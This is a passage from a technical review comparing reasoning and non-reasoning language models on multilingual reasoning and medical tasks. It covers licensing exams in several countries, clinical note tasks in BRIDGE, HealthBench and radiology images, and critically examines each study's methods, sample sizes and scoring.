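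Lasbordes and colleagues trained copies of a Qwen model on about 500,000 examples per language. They reduced the remaining gap by replacing a block of middle layers in a copy that thinks in, say, French with the same layers from the English copy. The model still thought in French but reasoned better. Part of what a model learns from English reasoning may therefore sit in layers that do not determine which language it writes in.

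*MET* (2026) reports that training improved a model's moral reasoning. Before training, telling the model to think in the user's language lowered its score by 2.17 points on average. After training, it did about 90% of its thinking in that language without being told to, and scored 1.23 points higher than the original model had when free to think in English. The gain may come from practice at moral reasoning rather than from the change of language.

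### Errors from translating while thinking

*The Reasoning Lingua Franca* tried to count the errors introduced by thinking in English. GPT-4o-mini read QwQ-32B's English reasoning traces for the questions it got wrong and judged whether each trace mistranslated or left out part of the question. On school mathematics, the share of traces with such an error ranged from 77% in low-resource languages to 30% in high-resource ones. On GPQA Diamond, it ranged from 44% to 33%.

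The paper treats these as errors that thinking in the question's language would have avoided, but the judge did not check this. A model that mistranslates a Swahili sentence might also misunderstand it when thinking in Swahili. The judge also agreed with human readers on only 77% of 150 cases. Thinking in English was still more accurate overall, so thinking in the question's language must usually introduce more errors than it prevents.

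The Hindi problem about sending two letters to each person shows how such an error can happen. In its English trace, the model quotes one Hindi sentence and translates it correctly, but it only paraphrases the sentence it gets wrong. Quoting helps prevent misreadings only of the phrases that are quoted. The wording of the question may also have contributed to the error, because the Hindi word for "each" in the misread sentence can go with either "they" or "week".

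Thinking in English seems more likely to do harm on cultural questions, but the evidence is limited. Tam and colleagues found that thinking in a country's main language improved scores on a test of cultural knowledge only in certain regions, by an average of 1.0 point in southern Europe and 2.9 points in Oceania. The Oceania figure is hard to interpret because the main language of Australia and New Zealand is English.

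Thinking in English usually best preserves the reasoning advantage for mathematics and science questions in a low-resource language, as long as the model reads the question correctly. In a high-resource language, a capable model can often think in either English or that language with little loss in performance. English is riskier when the answer depends on exact wording that a translation might lose. Readers who do not know English also cannot use the working to check the answer.

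## Medical examinations in English and other languages

Reasoning models usually beat matched non-reasoning models on medical exams, in English and in other languages. In the best-controlled comparisons, the advantage on multiple-choice questions is about 3 to 7 points, smaller than in mathematics. Some studies report a tie or a loss, but most of their exams had too few questions, or left too little room for improvement, to show an advantage of that size. In one large French study, an output limit cut off some models' thinking before they could answer.

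### Training on medical reasoning

Training on s1's mostly mathematical examples made a Qwen model worse at medicine. In *m1*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) used much the same method with medical questions. They started with about 196,000 questions and removed any that either the 7-billion or the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Instruct model could answer. DeepSeek-R1 wrote solutions to the rest, and they kept the roughly 23,000 that reached the right answer. They trained the 7-billion-parameter model on all 23,000 and, separately, on 1,000 examples balanced across medical fields, but trained the 32-billion-parameter model only on the 1,000.

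The table compares these m1 models with the original Qwen models, which had a prompt to think step by step.

| Test | Qwen 7B | After 1,000 examples | After 23,000 examples | Qwen 32B | After 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US licensing exam (MedQA) | 64.5% | 71.0% | 75.8% | 74.9% | 83.5% |
| Medbullets, five options | 42.9% | 52.0% | 59.7% | 54.2% | 67.9% |
| Expert-level questions (MedXpertQA) | 13.2% | 16.3% | 19.8% | 14.6% | 25.5% |
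| Medical questions in MMLU-Pro | 62.2% | 65.2% | 65.9% | 74.7% | 76.9% |
| Medical questions in GPQA | 52.6% | 51.8% | 53.1% | 64.9% | 66.7% |
| Average of all ten test sets | 53.4% | 57.8% | 60.3% | 61.0% | 68.2% |

With the same 1,000 examples, the larger model gained about 7 points and the smaller one about 4. Huang, Wu and colleagues think the larger model gained more because it contains more medical knowledge.

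The average somewhat overstates the advantage because it counts questions from Medbullets, a study site for the US licensing exam, twice, once with four answer options and once with five. Without Medbullets, the larger model's advantage is 5.7 points. The Medbullets questions also resemble part of m1's training data, which came from the same exam. The larger model gained only about 2 points on the medical questions in MMLU-Pro and GPQA, although it gained 11 on the much harder MedXpertQA.

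Some of m1's gain could come from practice on medical questions, and long reasoning may add little. A comparison in *O1 Replication Journey* (2025) helps to separate the two effects. Huang, Geng and colleagues trained three models on 500 long solutions to medical questions, which OpenAI's o1 models wrote as an inner monologue with doubts and corrections. They also trained the same models on ordinary step-by-step answers from GPT-4o. The scores below are averages over 2,227 questions from MedQA, Medbullets and a collection of difficult cases from the medical journal JAMA.

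| Model | Direct answer | Step-by-step prompt | Trained on ordinary answers | Trained on long monologues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64.2% | 65.9% | 67.1% | 70.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 71.4% | 73.6% | 74.5% | 77.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.8% | 69.1% | 70.9% | 77.2% |

The models scored 3.1, 2.9 and 6.2 points higher when trained on the monologues than when trained on the ordinary answers. The two smaller differences barely exceed their margins of error, which are about 2.6 points. The gains may also simply reflect that o1 was a better teacher of medicine than GPT-4o. Still, all three models did better with long reasoning. Qwen gained more at 72 billion parameters than at 32 billion, but Llama at 70 billion gained no more than the smaller Qwen, so size can't be the only factor.

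Prompting small models to reason step by step sometimes lowers their scores. Average scores fell by 0.7 to 3.4 points for two 7-billion-parameter models and one 20-billion-parameter model. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B, gained 2.1 points from such a prompt in the *m1* experiments, so the effect depends on the prompt or the questions.

The JAMA result for o1-mini, OpenAI's small reasoning model, is misleading because Huang, Geng and colleagues chose the 646 cases so that the model would fail half of them. It scored 50.0%, compared with 63.8% for GPT-4o answering directly. On the other two tests, which they had not selected this way, o1-mini scored 2 to 3 points higher than GPT-4o.

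### Where longer thinking stops helping

The m1 models became more accurate as their thinking budget grew to about 4,000 tokens, and then improved little or got worse. Forcing them to continue by adding "Wait" barely helped. This may be partly because most of the solutions they were trained on were only about 1,000 tokens long, and few exceeded 3,000. The solutions in s1's training set were several times longer.

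Huang, Wu and colleagues blame gaps and errors in medical knowledge, and give examples of both. One question depended on the fact that the anterior ethmoidal artery, which supplies part of the nose, belongs to the internal carotid system. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on 1,000 examples did not produce this fact and answered wrongly, despite reasoning for longer than the other two m1 models, which answered correctly after brief reasoning.

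The other example concerns a girl whose kidneys have fused at their lower ends. The model had to name the artery that stopped them from rising to their normal position before birth, and it first gave the right answer, the inferior mesenteric artery. When the researchers made it reason again, it introduced false anatomy and changed to a wrong answer. In a further example, repeated reasoning also failed to correct a factual error.

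These examples show that longer thinking can fail to correct wrong knowledge, but not how often this happens. The first model may have stored the fact about the artery without being able to recall it, as Calderon and colleagues found with many facts from Wikipedia. The model trained on 23,000 examples could have learned the fact from them or become better at recalling it.

Longer thinking can also lead a model to a fact it missed at first. Huang, Geng and colleagues describe a 72-year-old man with a chronic blood disorder, hardened areas in his bones and scar tissue around his kidneys. The original Qwen2.5-72B diagnosed myelofibrosis, a known complication of the blood disorder. The version trained on monologues considered myelofibrosis and half a dozen other diseases, then recalled that scarring around the kidneys is typical of Erdheim-Chester disease, a rare condition and the correct diagnosis.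 The training set had only 500 examples, so the original model had probably stored this fact too.

### French exam questions

*MediQAl* (Bazoge, 2025) is a large non-English test of 32,603 questions from websites where French medical students prepare for their exams. Some questions have one right option out of five, some have several right options, and some ask for a short written answer. Bazoge tested 14 models, and the table shows the three pairs that the study compares directly. A language model marked the written answers, and their scores are scaled to 100 here.

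| Models, non-reasoning → reasoning | One right option | Several right options, exact match | Several right options, partial credit | Written answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o3 | 60.95 → 73.15 | 43.65 → 55.05 | 74.04 → 79.70 | 68.83 → 82.16 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 63.32 → 67.03 | 46.13 → 48.88 | 76.45 → 77.54 | 52.19 → 74.29 |
| Llama 3.3 70B → R1-distilled Llama 70B | 43.36 → 47.27 | 18.47 → about 20.8 | 60.29 → 38.07 | 47.31 → 65.70 |

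Only the last two pairs are matched. R1 and V3 share a base model, and DeepSeek distilled R1 into Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. Bazoge treats o3 as the reasoning version of GPT-4o, but OpenAI hasn't published which model it built o3 from. The tested o3 was also eight months newer than the tested GPT-4o, so other improvements may explain part of its 12-point lead. In the two matched pairs, the reasoning model leads by 3.7 and 3.9 points on questions with one right option. With 4,343 questions, the margin of error is about 2 points, so chance is unlikely to explain either lead.

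R1's lead over V3 is much larger on written answers, at 22 points, but V3's score there looks too low. V3 beat GPT-4o on both kinds of multiple-choice question, yet on written answers it scored 17 points below GPT-4o and 7 below the smaller Qwen2.5-72B. V3 may have lost marks for the form of its answers, in which case the 22-point lead exaggerates the benefit of reasoning. The distilled Llama probably lost marks for form too, because it sometimes invented options while reasoning about an open question and then answered with only a letter.

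Reasoning models had a larger advantage on questions about applying knowledge, which GPT-4o had labelled "reasoning", than on questions about recall, which it had labelled "understanding". Averaged over the three pairs, the advantage on questions with one right option was 10.7 points for reasoning and 4.0 for understanding. On questions with several right options, scored by exact match, it was 9.9 and 3.5 points. For written answers, the two advantages were closer, at 18.8 and 16.6 points.

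A manual check of 858 questions found that 8.4% were clearly mislabelled. The labels also overlap heavily with question format, since most reasoning questions describe a patient and most understanding questions have no case. Reasoning models might gain because they read a long case more carefully, draw better conclusions from it, or both.

### Cut-off answers and a filtered test

The distilled Llama scored 22 points lower than the ordinary Llama on partial credit, by far the largest loss in the study. But it scored slightly higher by exact match on the same 3,384 questions. The results conflict because the two measures treat missing answers differently.

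Partial credit is the number of options that are both chosen and correct, divided by the number that are chosen, correct or both. If the correct options are A, C and D, a model that picks A and C gets two-thirds of a point in partial credit and zero for exact match. The ordinary Llama often earned partial credit this way. A model that never reaches an answer gets zero on both measures, which lowers its partial-credit score far more than its exact-match score.

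Bazoge limited the open-weight reasoning models to 8,192 tokens and found from their output that some reached the limit before they finished reasoning. The study does not report how often this happened. If the distilled Llama earned as much partial credit as the ordinary Llama whenever it answered, it must have failed to give a usable answer to about 37% of the questions. It may also have chosen too few options in some answers, which would lower that estimate. The limit did not apply to o3 or the full R1, and neither scored below its non-reasoning counterpart on any of these measures.

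A higher token limit might not recover all the lost marks. The distilled Llama fell 27 points behind on understanding questions but only 11 behind on reasoning questions. If cut-off answers caused most of these losses, the model ran out of tokens more often on the understanding questions, which mainly tested recall. Boizard and colleagues found that long traces often mean a model is stuck, so the distilled Llama may have been searching for facts it could not recall.

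The choice of questions also affects the results. Bazoge removed every multiple-choice question that at least one of three small non-reasoning models answered correctly, which left about a quarter of the single-answer questions and a third of the multiple-answer ones. This filtering also pushed small models' scores below chance. On questions with five options, where guessing would score 20%, the R1-distilled models with 7 and 8 billion parameters scored 12.6% and 8.3%, and two non-reasoning models of similar size scored 12% to 13%. Cut-off answers probably lowered the distilled models' scores further, so these figures are a poor measure of reasoning in small models.

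For large models, the filter probably makes the advantage look bigger, because it removes easy questions that both models in a pair would get right. If both models in each pair did equally well on the removed questions, R1's lead over V3 would shrink from 3.7 points to 0.9 on the whole set, and o3's lead over GPT-4o from 12.2 to 3.1.

### Chinese exams

Tang, Chen and Wang (2026), in *Performance benchmarking of LLMs on Chinese national medical licensing education*, found similarly small leads without such a filter. They translated 198 practice questions for the Chinese licensing exam into English and gave both versions to six models. Across the two languages, R1 scored 91.0% and V3 89.8%, while o3 scored 86.1% and GPT-4o 82.8%.

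Both differences could be due to chance. V3 missed about 10% of the questions. Even if R1 had answered a third of those correctly, its lead would have been 3.4 points, which is less than the margin of error of roughly 4 to 6 points. The margin depends on how far the two language versions of a question count as separate questions. Tang and colleagues also found no significant effect of language, but with six models and 198 questions they could have missed a moderate one.

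In *OpenMedEval*, Bi, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested 172 open-weight models on 326,100 questions, 99.9% of them in Chinese, from 93 datasets. They report that reasoning models lead by 20 to 40 points. That figure compares whole families of models. For example, the R1 family averaged 68.9%, compared with 42.1% for Qwen2.5 and 35.1% for Llama. The lead doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the families also differ in size, training data and command of Chinese, and because *OpenMedEval* counts Qwen3 as a non-reasoning family although its hybrid models can reason.

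The strangest result is that the distilled Llama 70B came first with 81.8%, ahead of the full R1, a larger reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, which scored 76.0%. The 5.8-point lead has a 95% interval of 4.0 to 7.6, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. It comes mainly from exams for chief physicians, the most senior grade, where the distilled model scored higher on all 32 datasets and led by 13.3 points on average. On the entry-level licensing exams, the full R1 led by 3.7 points.

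Bi and colleagues limited every model to 2,048 tokens and usually marked a cut-off answer as wrong. This could have lowered the full R1's score more if its reasoning was longer, but they did not count the cut-off answers. They report that 99.2% of the R1 family's replies had the required form, so cut-off answers could explain the gap only if nearly all the faulty replies came from the full R1. They also suggest that the full R1 may be at a disadvantage because it uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token, but they have no evidence that this caused the gap.

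Other figures suggest that the models were not all tested in the same way. Models with 7 to 14 billion parameters finished more than 1,000 times faster than the distilled Llama 70B. Size alone can't explain that difference, so many of the smaller models must have written much shorter answers. On the US licensing exam, five of the ten leading models have scores that fit a set of 374 questions. The other five, including the distilled Llama and the full R1, have scores such as 95.5%, which are impossible with 374 questions but fit a set of 200. Until someone repeats the test, the result is weak evidence that distillation produces a better medical model than the original.

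### National exams near the ceiling

*Performance of Large Language Models on the Brazilian National Medical Education Examination* (da Silva, Roeder and colleagues, 2026) found no clear difference between the leading reasoning models and GPT-4o on Brazil's national exam for medical graduates. GPT-5 scored 94.3%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 93.9% and GPT-4o 90.9%. Grok 4, another reasoning model, scored 88.1%. No two of these models differ only in whether they use reasoning.

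Each model took the exam five times, but repeating the same 99 questions doesn't make the sample of questions larger. The margin of error for GPT-5's lead over GPT-4o is about 7 points, and GPT-4o was only 9 points short of a perfect score. A correct answer couldn't earn one of those points because the answer key was wrong. All ten main models chose B on a question about health beliefs in indigenous communities, and the exam authority later changed the official answer from D to B.

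*Performance of ChatGPT and Large Language Models on Medical Licensing Exams Worldwide* (Kasagga, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025) combined 120 evaluations in nine languages. On average, o1 scored 95.4%, R1 92.0% and GPT-4o 89.4%. These averages don't show whether reasoning models keep their advantage in other languages, because o1 and R1 had only two evaluations each, compared with 12 for GPT-4o. Both evaluations of o1 used the US exam in English, while those of GPT-4o included exams in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish.

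The Swiss study *Performance Evaluation of Large Language Models in Multilingual Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (Strasser, Anschuetz and colleagues, 2026) had a better design for comparing languages, since its 114 questions exist in official German, French and Italian versions. However, it allowed only ten tokens per answer, so no model could reason first. When two of the models later explained their wrong answers, reviewers found that some explanations had the medical facts right but ignored or misjudged details in the question. Reasoning might correct some errors of this kind, but the study did not test that.

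### Diagnoses marked by physicians

Multiple-choice exams don't show whether a model can explain a diagnosis. Bazoge, Corvellec and colleagues (2026) wrote 180 short patient cases in French and translated them into English for *Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models*. Two physicians marked each answer out of 18, with 3 points for the diagnosis and 15 for the explanation.

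| Model | Median mark, English | Median mark, French | Full marks for diagnosis, English | Full marks for diagnosis, French | Average lead of English, in points out of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 18 | 18 | 85.8% | 86.4% | 0.08 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16 | 16 | 78.1% | 76.1% | 0.37 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 17 | 16 | 77.8% | 71.4% | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 17 | 16 | 68.1% | 63.3% | 0.91 |

The reasoning model o3 did best, but R1, also a reasoning model, did no better overall than GPT-4-Turbo, an older non-reasoning model. R1's diagnoses were at least as good as GPT-4-Turbo's, so it lost marks on its explanations. This comparison also lacks matched pairs of reasoning and non-reasoning models.

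The marking scheme made it hard to distinguish between good models. For example, an explanation that added no outside medical knowledge automatically got all 3 points for the accuracy of such knowledge. Agreement between the physicians was also low for the best models. For o3, it was 0.22 in English and 0.15 in French, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, partly because nearly all of o3's marks were high.

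Both reasoning models had a smaller gap between English and French than the non-reasoning models, and o3's gap was indistinguishable from zero. The diagnoses o3 gave were equally good in both languages. It often got full marks in both, so the scale could have hidden a gap, but about 14% of its diagnoses fell short of full marks, which left some room for a difference to show.

*Reasoning vs. conventional large language models for BI-RADS educational questions answering* reports a clearer difference on questions about BI-RADS, a standard system for reporting breast scans. Three radiologists gave two reasoning models a median mark of 3.7 and six non-reasoning models 2.7, but the two groups of models are not matched here either.

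### Ties, losses and missing knowledge

The table gives the most likely explanation for each tie or loss. Each difference is the reasoning model's score minus the other model's, in percentage points unless marked otherwise.

| Models and test | Questions | Matched pair | Difference | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Llama and Llama 3.3 70B, French, partial credit | 3,384 | Yes | −22.2 | Cut-off answers |
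| o1-mini and GPT-4o, JAMA cases in English | 646 | No | −13.8 | Cases chosen because o1-mini failed half |
| R1 and V3, Chinese exam in two languages | 198 | Yes | +1.2 | Small sample and high scores |
| o3 and GPT-4o, Chinese exam in two languages | 198 | No | +3.3 | Small sample |
| GPT-5 and GPT-4o, Brazilian exam | 99 | No | +3.4 | Small sample and high scores |
| Grok 4 and GPT-4o, Brazilian exam | 99 | No | −2.8 | Small sample |
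| R1 and GPT-4-Turbo, French cases | 180 | No | 0 out of 18 (medians) | Marking scheme with a low ceiling |

Missing knowledge may contribute to some of these results, though it is not the most likely explanation for any of them. Its effect is easier to see in questions that both kinds of model get wrong. One question on the Brazilian exam described a patient who had abandoned tuberculosis treatment and had two conflicting test results. Brazil's health ministry recommends growing a culture and testing it for drug resistance. Seven of the ten main models chose the same wrong answer, and several, notably Gemini 2.5 Pro, tended to recommend restarting the standard treatment or repeating a test. Charcot, a commercial system specialized in Brazilian medicine, answered correctly every time and scored highest on the exam, at 97.0%. Its developer has not disclosed how it works, so da Silva and colleagues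 could not tell whether it had learned the guideline or looked it up.

*Performance of Reasoning and Comparator Large Language Models on Nephrology Multiple-choice Questions* describes the same problem in Japan. On questions for kidney specialists renewing their certification, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the non-reasoning GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. But all four models often failed questions about Japanese guidelines or disease prevalence in Japan.

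## Patient records and open-ended health questions

Thinking helps less reliably in clinical work than on medical exams. In the largest study of patient records, asking models to reason step by step lowered most of their scores. But that drop came from a prompt, and in the same study's data, hybrid models did better with thinking on than off. On open-ended health questions and medical images, thinking usually adds a few points.

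### How a patient note differs from an exam question

Exam questions give the relevant facts in full sentences and require one decision. Clinicians write notes for colleagues in fragments and abbreviations, and they mix the patient's past with the present. For example, a note might read "c/o CP x3d, denies SOB, h/o MI 2015", which means the patient has had chest pain for three days, reports no shortness of breath and had a heart attack in 2015. If the task is to list current symptoms, the answer is chest pain alone. The model has to decode the shorthand, leave out the denied symptom and the old heart attack, and give the answer in the required format, none of which requires difficult deduction.

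Assigning a diagnosis code also tests memory. In ICD-10, the international list of disease codes, C50.4 stands for cancer in the upper outer quadrant of the breast. A model can work out the tumour's location from a note, but it has to recall the code.

*BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) contains 87 tasks in nine languages, 68 based on health records or case reports and 19 on online consultations. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 44.2 out of 100, although it had scored 92 on US medical licensing questions in an earlier study. The two scores use different measures, so the gap between them exaggerates the difference in difficulty. Medical coding was plainly hard, though, since the best model scored 9.9 without worked examples.

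### The effect of a step-by-step prompt

Several of the same researchers then used these tasks to test written reasoning. In *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) gave 95 models two versions of each prompt, telling them either to answer in a fixed format with no explanation or to write a detailed step-by-step analysis before answering.

With the step-by-step prompt, 82 models had lower average scores. GPT-4o lost 3.5 points, DeepSeek-R1 lost 2.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 1.6. Another 13 models improved, ten of them by less than a point. Four other wordings of the prompt, tested on four models, also lowered the scores each time.

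Wu, Xie and colleagues conclude that weaker models lose more, but this holds only for losses measured as a percentage of the starting score. They divided the models into five groups by their direct-answer scores and found an average relative loss of 5.8% in the strongest group and 9.9% in the weakest. The same loss in points is a larger percentage of a lower score. Calculated from the published scores, the average loss was between 2.4 and 2.6 points in the four stronger groups and 1.9 points in the weakest. The close linear relationship in the paper (R² = 0.973) is a fit to the five groups' average relative losses, so it doesn't show that weaker models lose more points.

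### Where the written reasoning went wrong

To see whether longer reasoning did more harm, the team sorted each model's answers to each task by the number of words before the final answer, then compared the two prompts on the same questions. GPT-4o's relative loss grew from about 5% on the questions with the shortest reasoning to about 15% on those with the longest. For MeLLaMA, a medical model, it grew from about 5% to 22%.

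Comparing the same questions removes much of the effect of difficulty, but it doesn't show that length caused the loss. A model may write more because the note has confused it, as Boizard and colleagues found with long traces in general. But when *BRIDGE* compared different recent models with at least 30 billion parameters, those that wrote longer outputs did better on English classification tasks.

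A second analysis measured how closely the reasoning stuck to the note. A program extracted the medical concepts from both texts and calculated

overlap = concepts in both / concepts in either

coverage = concepts in both / concepts in the note.

If a note contains 10 concepts and the reasoning mentions 8, of which 6 come from the note, the overlap is 50% (6 of the 12 distinct concepts in either text) and the coverage is 60% (6 of the note's 10). When overlap or coverage was high, scores were higher and the step-by-step prompt lowered them less. Scores for direct answers were also higher, so the notes with high overlap were probably easier. The smaller loss is therefore better evidence than the higher scores that straying from the note does harm.

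OpenAI's o3 also checked the reasoning of four models for errors on three tasks, one predicting death in hospital and two diagnosing disease. It found unsupported or false claims in 7.7% of GPT-4o's answers and in 23% to 28% of those from the other three models. MeLLaMA left out important facts in 87.8% of its answers, compared with 3% or less for the rest. A clinical expert reviewed a sample of the errors o3 flagged and confirmed at least 97% of them, but this does not measure how many errors o3 missed. One recurring mistake was to treat a condition from the patient's history as current.

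These error rates describe the reasoning but don't show how much it harmed the answers. A model can make the same mistake when it answers directly, with no written reasoning to inspect.

### Scoring rules and long answers

Some of the loss may come from how the study scores answers. On extraction tasks, a model gets credit for an item only if the item and all its attributes, such as whether a symptom is current, match the reference. A correct finding worded slightly differently can therefore count as an error.

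*BRIDGE* scores summaries and written answers with ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases an answer shares with a reference. If the reference has 10 words, a 10-word answer that shares 5 of them has 50% precision and 50% recall. A 40-word answer that shares 8 has 20% precision and 80% recall. F1, the usual way to combine the two, is 50% for the short answer and 32% for the long one, even though the long answer covers more of the reference. *BRIDGE* describes its ROUGE score as a measure of recall, which would favour long answers instead, so it is unclear whether its scores favour short or long answers.

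Only the final answer is scored, and a program has to find it after the reasoning. If the format is wrong, the program assigns a random label on classification tasks and a blank answer on extraction and writing tasks. Suppose a model's usable answers on an extraction task average 50 points. If the step-by-step prompt makes another 5% of its answers unusable, the score falls by about 2.5 points, which is roughly the typical loss in the study. Wu, Xie and colleagues don't report how much of the loss arose this way, but they excluded from the concept analysis any model with 10% or more invalid step-by-step answers.

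Worked examples helped far more than step-by-step instructions. With five examples in the prompt, 91 of the 95 models improved, and DeepSeek-R1 gained 7.2 points. Many of the original errors may therefore have occurred because the prompt didn't make clear what form of answer the task required.

*BRIDGE* doesn't break down the effect of the prompt by language, so it can't show whether written reasoning does more harm in some languages than in others. It does give direct-answer scores for each language, but the tasks differ between languages. Only one task allows a clean comparison. It tests whether a statement follows from a patient's history, and it exists in English and in a full Russian translation. Every model did better on the English version.

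### Models that were already thinking

DeepSeek-R1 produces a thinking trace before every answer by default, and Gemini 2.5 Flash does too unless a developer sets its thinking budget to zero. The study's appendix doesn't list thinking settings for either model. Both probably produced traces in the direct-answer condition as well, so their losses show the effect of asking for an explanation in addition to the trace.

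The study's best evidence on the effect of thinking comes from the Qwen3 hybrid models, whose scores it lists separately with thinking on and off. The table shows five of the eight pairs. Some thinking-off scores are calculated from the published differences.

| Qwen3 model | Direct answer, off → on | Advantage | Step-by-step prompt, off → on | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 33.9 → 40.0 | +6.1 | 33.3 → 37.1 | +3.8 |
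| 14B | 36.8 → 40.2 | +3.4 | 34.6 → 37.1 | +2.5 |
| 30B-A3B | 36.2 → 40.9 | +4.7 | 36.9 → 39.4 | +2.5 |
| 32B | 39.3 → 41.0 | +1.7 | 32.8 → 34.5 | +1.7 |
| 235B | 39.2 → 41.6 | +2.4 | 38.0 → 40.1 | +2.1 |

With the direct-answer prompt, thinking raised the scores of all eight pairs by 1.7 to 6.1 points. Each score has a margin of error of about 0.8 points, so the gains are unlikely to be due to chance. All five models in the table did best when they thought first and then gave only the answer. The paper's title is therefore misleading if readers take it to cover reasoning models, because the failures came mostly from asking for a visible explanation.

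Distillation did not bring the same benefit. The R1-distilled Llama 70B scored 39.8 on direct answers, and the original Llama 3.3 scored 39.9.

### Open-ended health questions

In HealthBench, a test from OpenAI, a model writes the next reply in a conversation with a patient or a health professional. Physicians wrote criteria for each reply that add points for good features and subtract points for errors. The score is the reply's total points divided by the maximum possible. Suppose a reply earns 5 points for sending the patient to hospital and 3 for asking about medication, but loses 4 for suggesting an unsafe dose. If no other criteria add points, the maximum is 8, so the reply scores 4/8, or 50%.

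OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5-thinking scored 46.2% on HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult conversations, while GPT-5-main scored 25.5%. This 20.7-point lead is very large, but reasoning may not account for all of it, because the two are separate models, successors to o3 and GPT-4o respectively, and may differ in other ways.

Newer results that compare the same models with thinking on and off suggest a much smaller advantage. The Korean company NAVER tested several of these models while developing a medical model, and the table uses scores from its *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026). HealthBench Professional contains 525 conversations that physicians wrote while testing an assistant for clinicians.

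| Model | HealthBench Hard, off → on | Change | HealthBench Professional, off → on | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 38.3 → 42.3 | +4.0 | 67.9 → 69.2 | +1.3 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 38.6 → 36.1 | −2.5 | 62.4 → 66.5 | +4.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.3 → 23.2 | +1.9 | 41.4 → 46.3 | +5.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 27.5 → 29.2 | +1.7 | 44.5 → 52.9 | +8.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 23.0 → 23.8 | +0.9 | 37.9 → 42.0 | +4.1 |
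| Qwen3.8-27B | 26.7 → 35.6 | +8.9 | 41.8 → 46.9 | +5.1 |

The six models gained an average of 2.5 points on HealthBench Hard and 4.6 on HealthBench Professional, compared with 10.0 on MedXpertQA, a difficult exam. The smallest changes in the table could easily be due to chance, but all six models improved on the Professional set. NAVER used a different model from the one OpenAI used to mark the replies, so the scores themselves are not comparable with those in the system card.

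HealthBench can favour longer replies because they have more chances to meet a criterion. NAVER trained a model in two ways, one rewarding each criterion separately and the other giving a single mark for the whole reply. With separate rewards, the model scored 56.2 on HealthBench Hard, compared with 50.5 for the single mark, but its replies were about twice as long. Adjusting for length reversed the order, with scores of 3.8 for separate rewards and 31.9 for the single mark.

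The scores in the table are not adjusted for length, so if thinking leads a model to write longer replies, part of its gain may come from the extra length. Adjusting for length also changes the ranking of models on HealthBench Hard, so small differences there are weak evidence about the quality of advice.

### Medical images

Thinking also helps with medical images, provided the model can read them. In *Medical Thinking with Multiple Images*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a test of 720 radiology cases with an average of eight images each. The model is given the images and a short history, then picks one of five diagnoses. Thinking raised GPT-5.2's score from 49.9% to 54.9%, GPT-5-mini's from 33.2% to 39.7% and GPT-5-nano's from 24.4% to 30.8%. GPT-5.2's gain is about as large as its margin of error, and the two smaller models' gains are larger than theirs.

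Most of the difficulty was in reading the images. Two medical experts checked 202 reasoning steps and found errors in 44, of which 77% involved misreading an image. When the researchers supplied a radiologist's summary of the findings, GPT-5's accuracy rose by 42 points. The radiologists probably knew the diagnosis when they wrote these summaries, so the gain may overstate what perfect image reading would achieve. Asking models to write their own descriptions first lowered accuracy by 3 to 12.5 points. The models then based their diagnoses on any misreadings in those descriptions. Thinking made the smallest Qwen3.5 model, with 0.8 billion parameters, substantially worse, mostly because the model kept repeating what it had misread.

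*Benchmarking the Thinking Mode of Multimodal Large Language Models in Clinical Tasks* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and ByteDance's Seed1.5-VL with thinking on and off. Thinking made little difference on short questions about a scan, and it slightly lowered Gemini's accuracy when the answer was free text. It helped somewhat more when the models had to describe the whole image.

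Thinking also made the answers less consistent. Hong and colleagues asked each yes-or-no question three times and counted how often all three answers agreed. Turning thinking on lowered this share by 8.8% for Gemini and by 0.84% for Seed1.5-VL. Answers that change when a question is repeated are a problem for clinicians even if average accuracy stays the same.

### Which clinical tasks gain

Reasoning tends to help more when it takes more steps to get from the patient's data to the answer. *Model and Task-Aware Test-Time Scaling Strategies*, a 2026 study in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, varied the token budget on several tasks. A larger budget gave most reasoning models little or no gain on PubMedQA, which supplies a research abstract and asks for yes, no or maybe. The larger budget improved their calculations from patient notes, which require finding the right values and combining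 them. Part of this gain must come from giving the models enough room to finish their working.

Wu, Xie and colleagues found that numbers and abbreviations were more common in reasoning that led to wrong answers, which seems to conflict with the gain on calculations. But all the answers they compared, right and wrong, were written with the step-by-step prompt, and notes full of laboratory values may be harder with or without that prompt.

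Revising answers to easy questions can make a model less accurate. When the 2026 study had the medical model m1 repeatedly reconsider its PubMedQA answers, more of its attempts included the right answer at some point, but fewer ended with it.

Tasks that depend on an arbitrary code or a fixed label set gain least from reasoning. *Instruction-Tuning Large Language Models with Medical Classification Data Improves ICD Coding* (2025) tested Qwen3 models on German tumour diagnoses. Turning on thinking made the models more than 100 times slower without improving accuracy, which often fell. In some cases it also produced more invalid answers. This comparison used only 10% of the test data, so small losses may be due to chance. Training on medical coding examples helped in almost every case.

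A model's reasoning also depends on the evidence it starts from. In the 2026 study, models readily abandoned correct reasoning when the prompt included an expert physician's comment favouring a wrong answer. Notes in patient records can also contain mistaken opinions, and a model that treats them as facts will reason from a false premise, as it does after misreading an image.

Training on the task itself can make thinking more useful. NAVER trained Gemma 4 31B on medical questions and simulated consultations, including some in which the patient left out important details. Before this training, thinking added 0.9 points on HealthBench Hard. Afterwards, the thinking version scored 9.6 points higher than the non-thinking version. NAVER trained the two versions separately and on slightly different tasks, so thinking may not account for the whole difference, and neither figure is adjusted for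 length.

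## Supplying the missing language or medical knowledge
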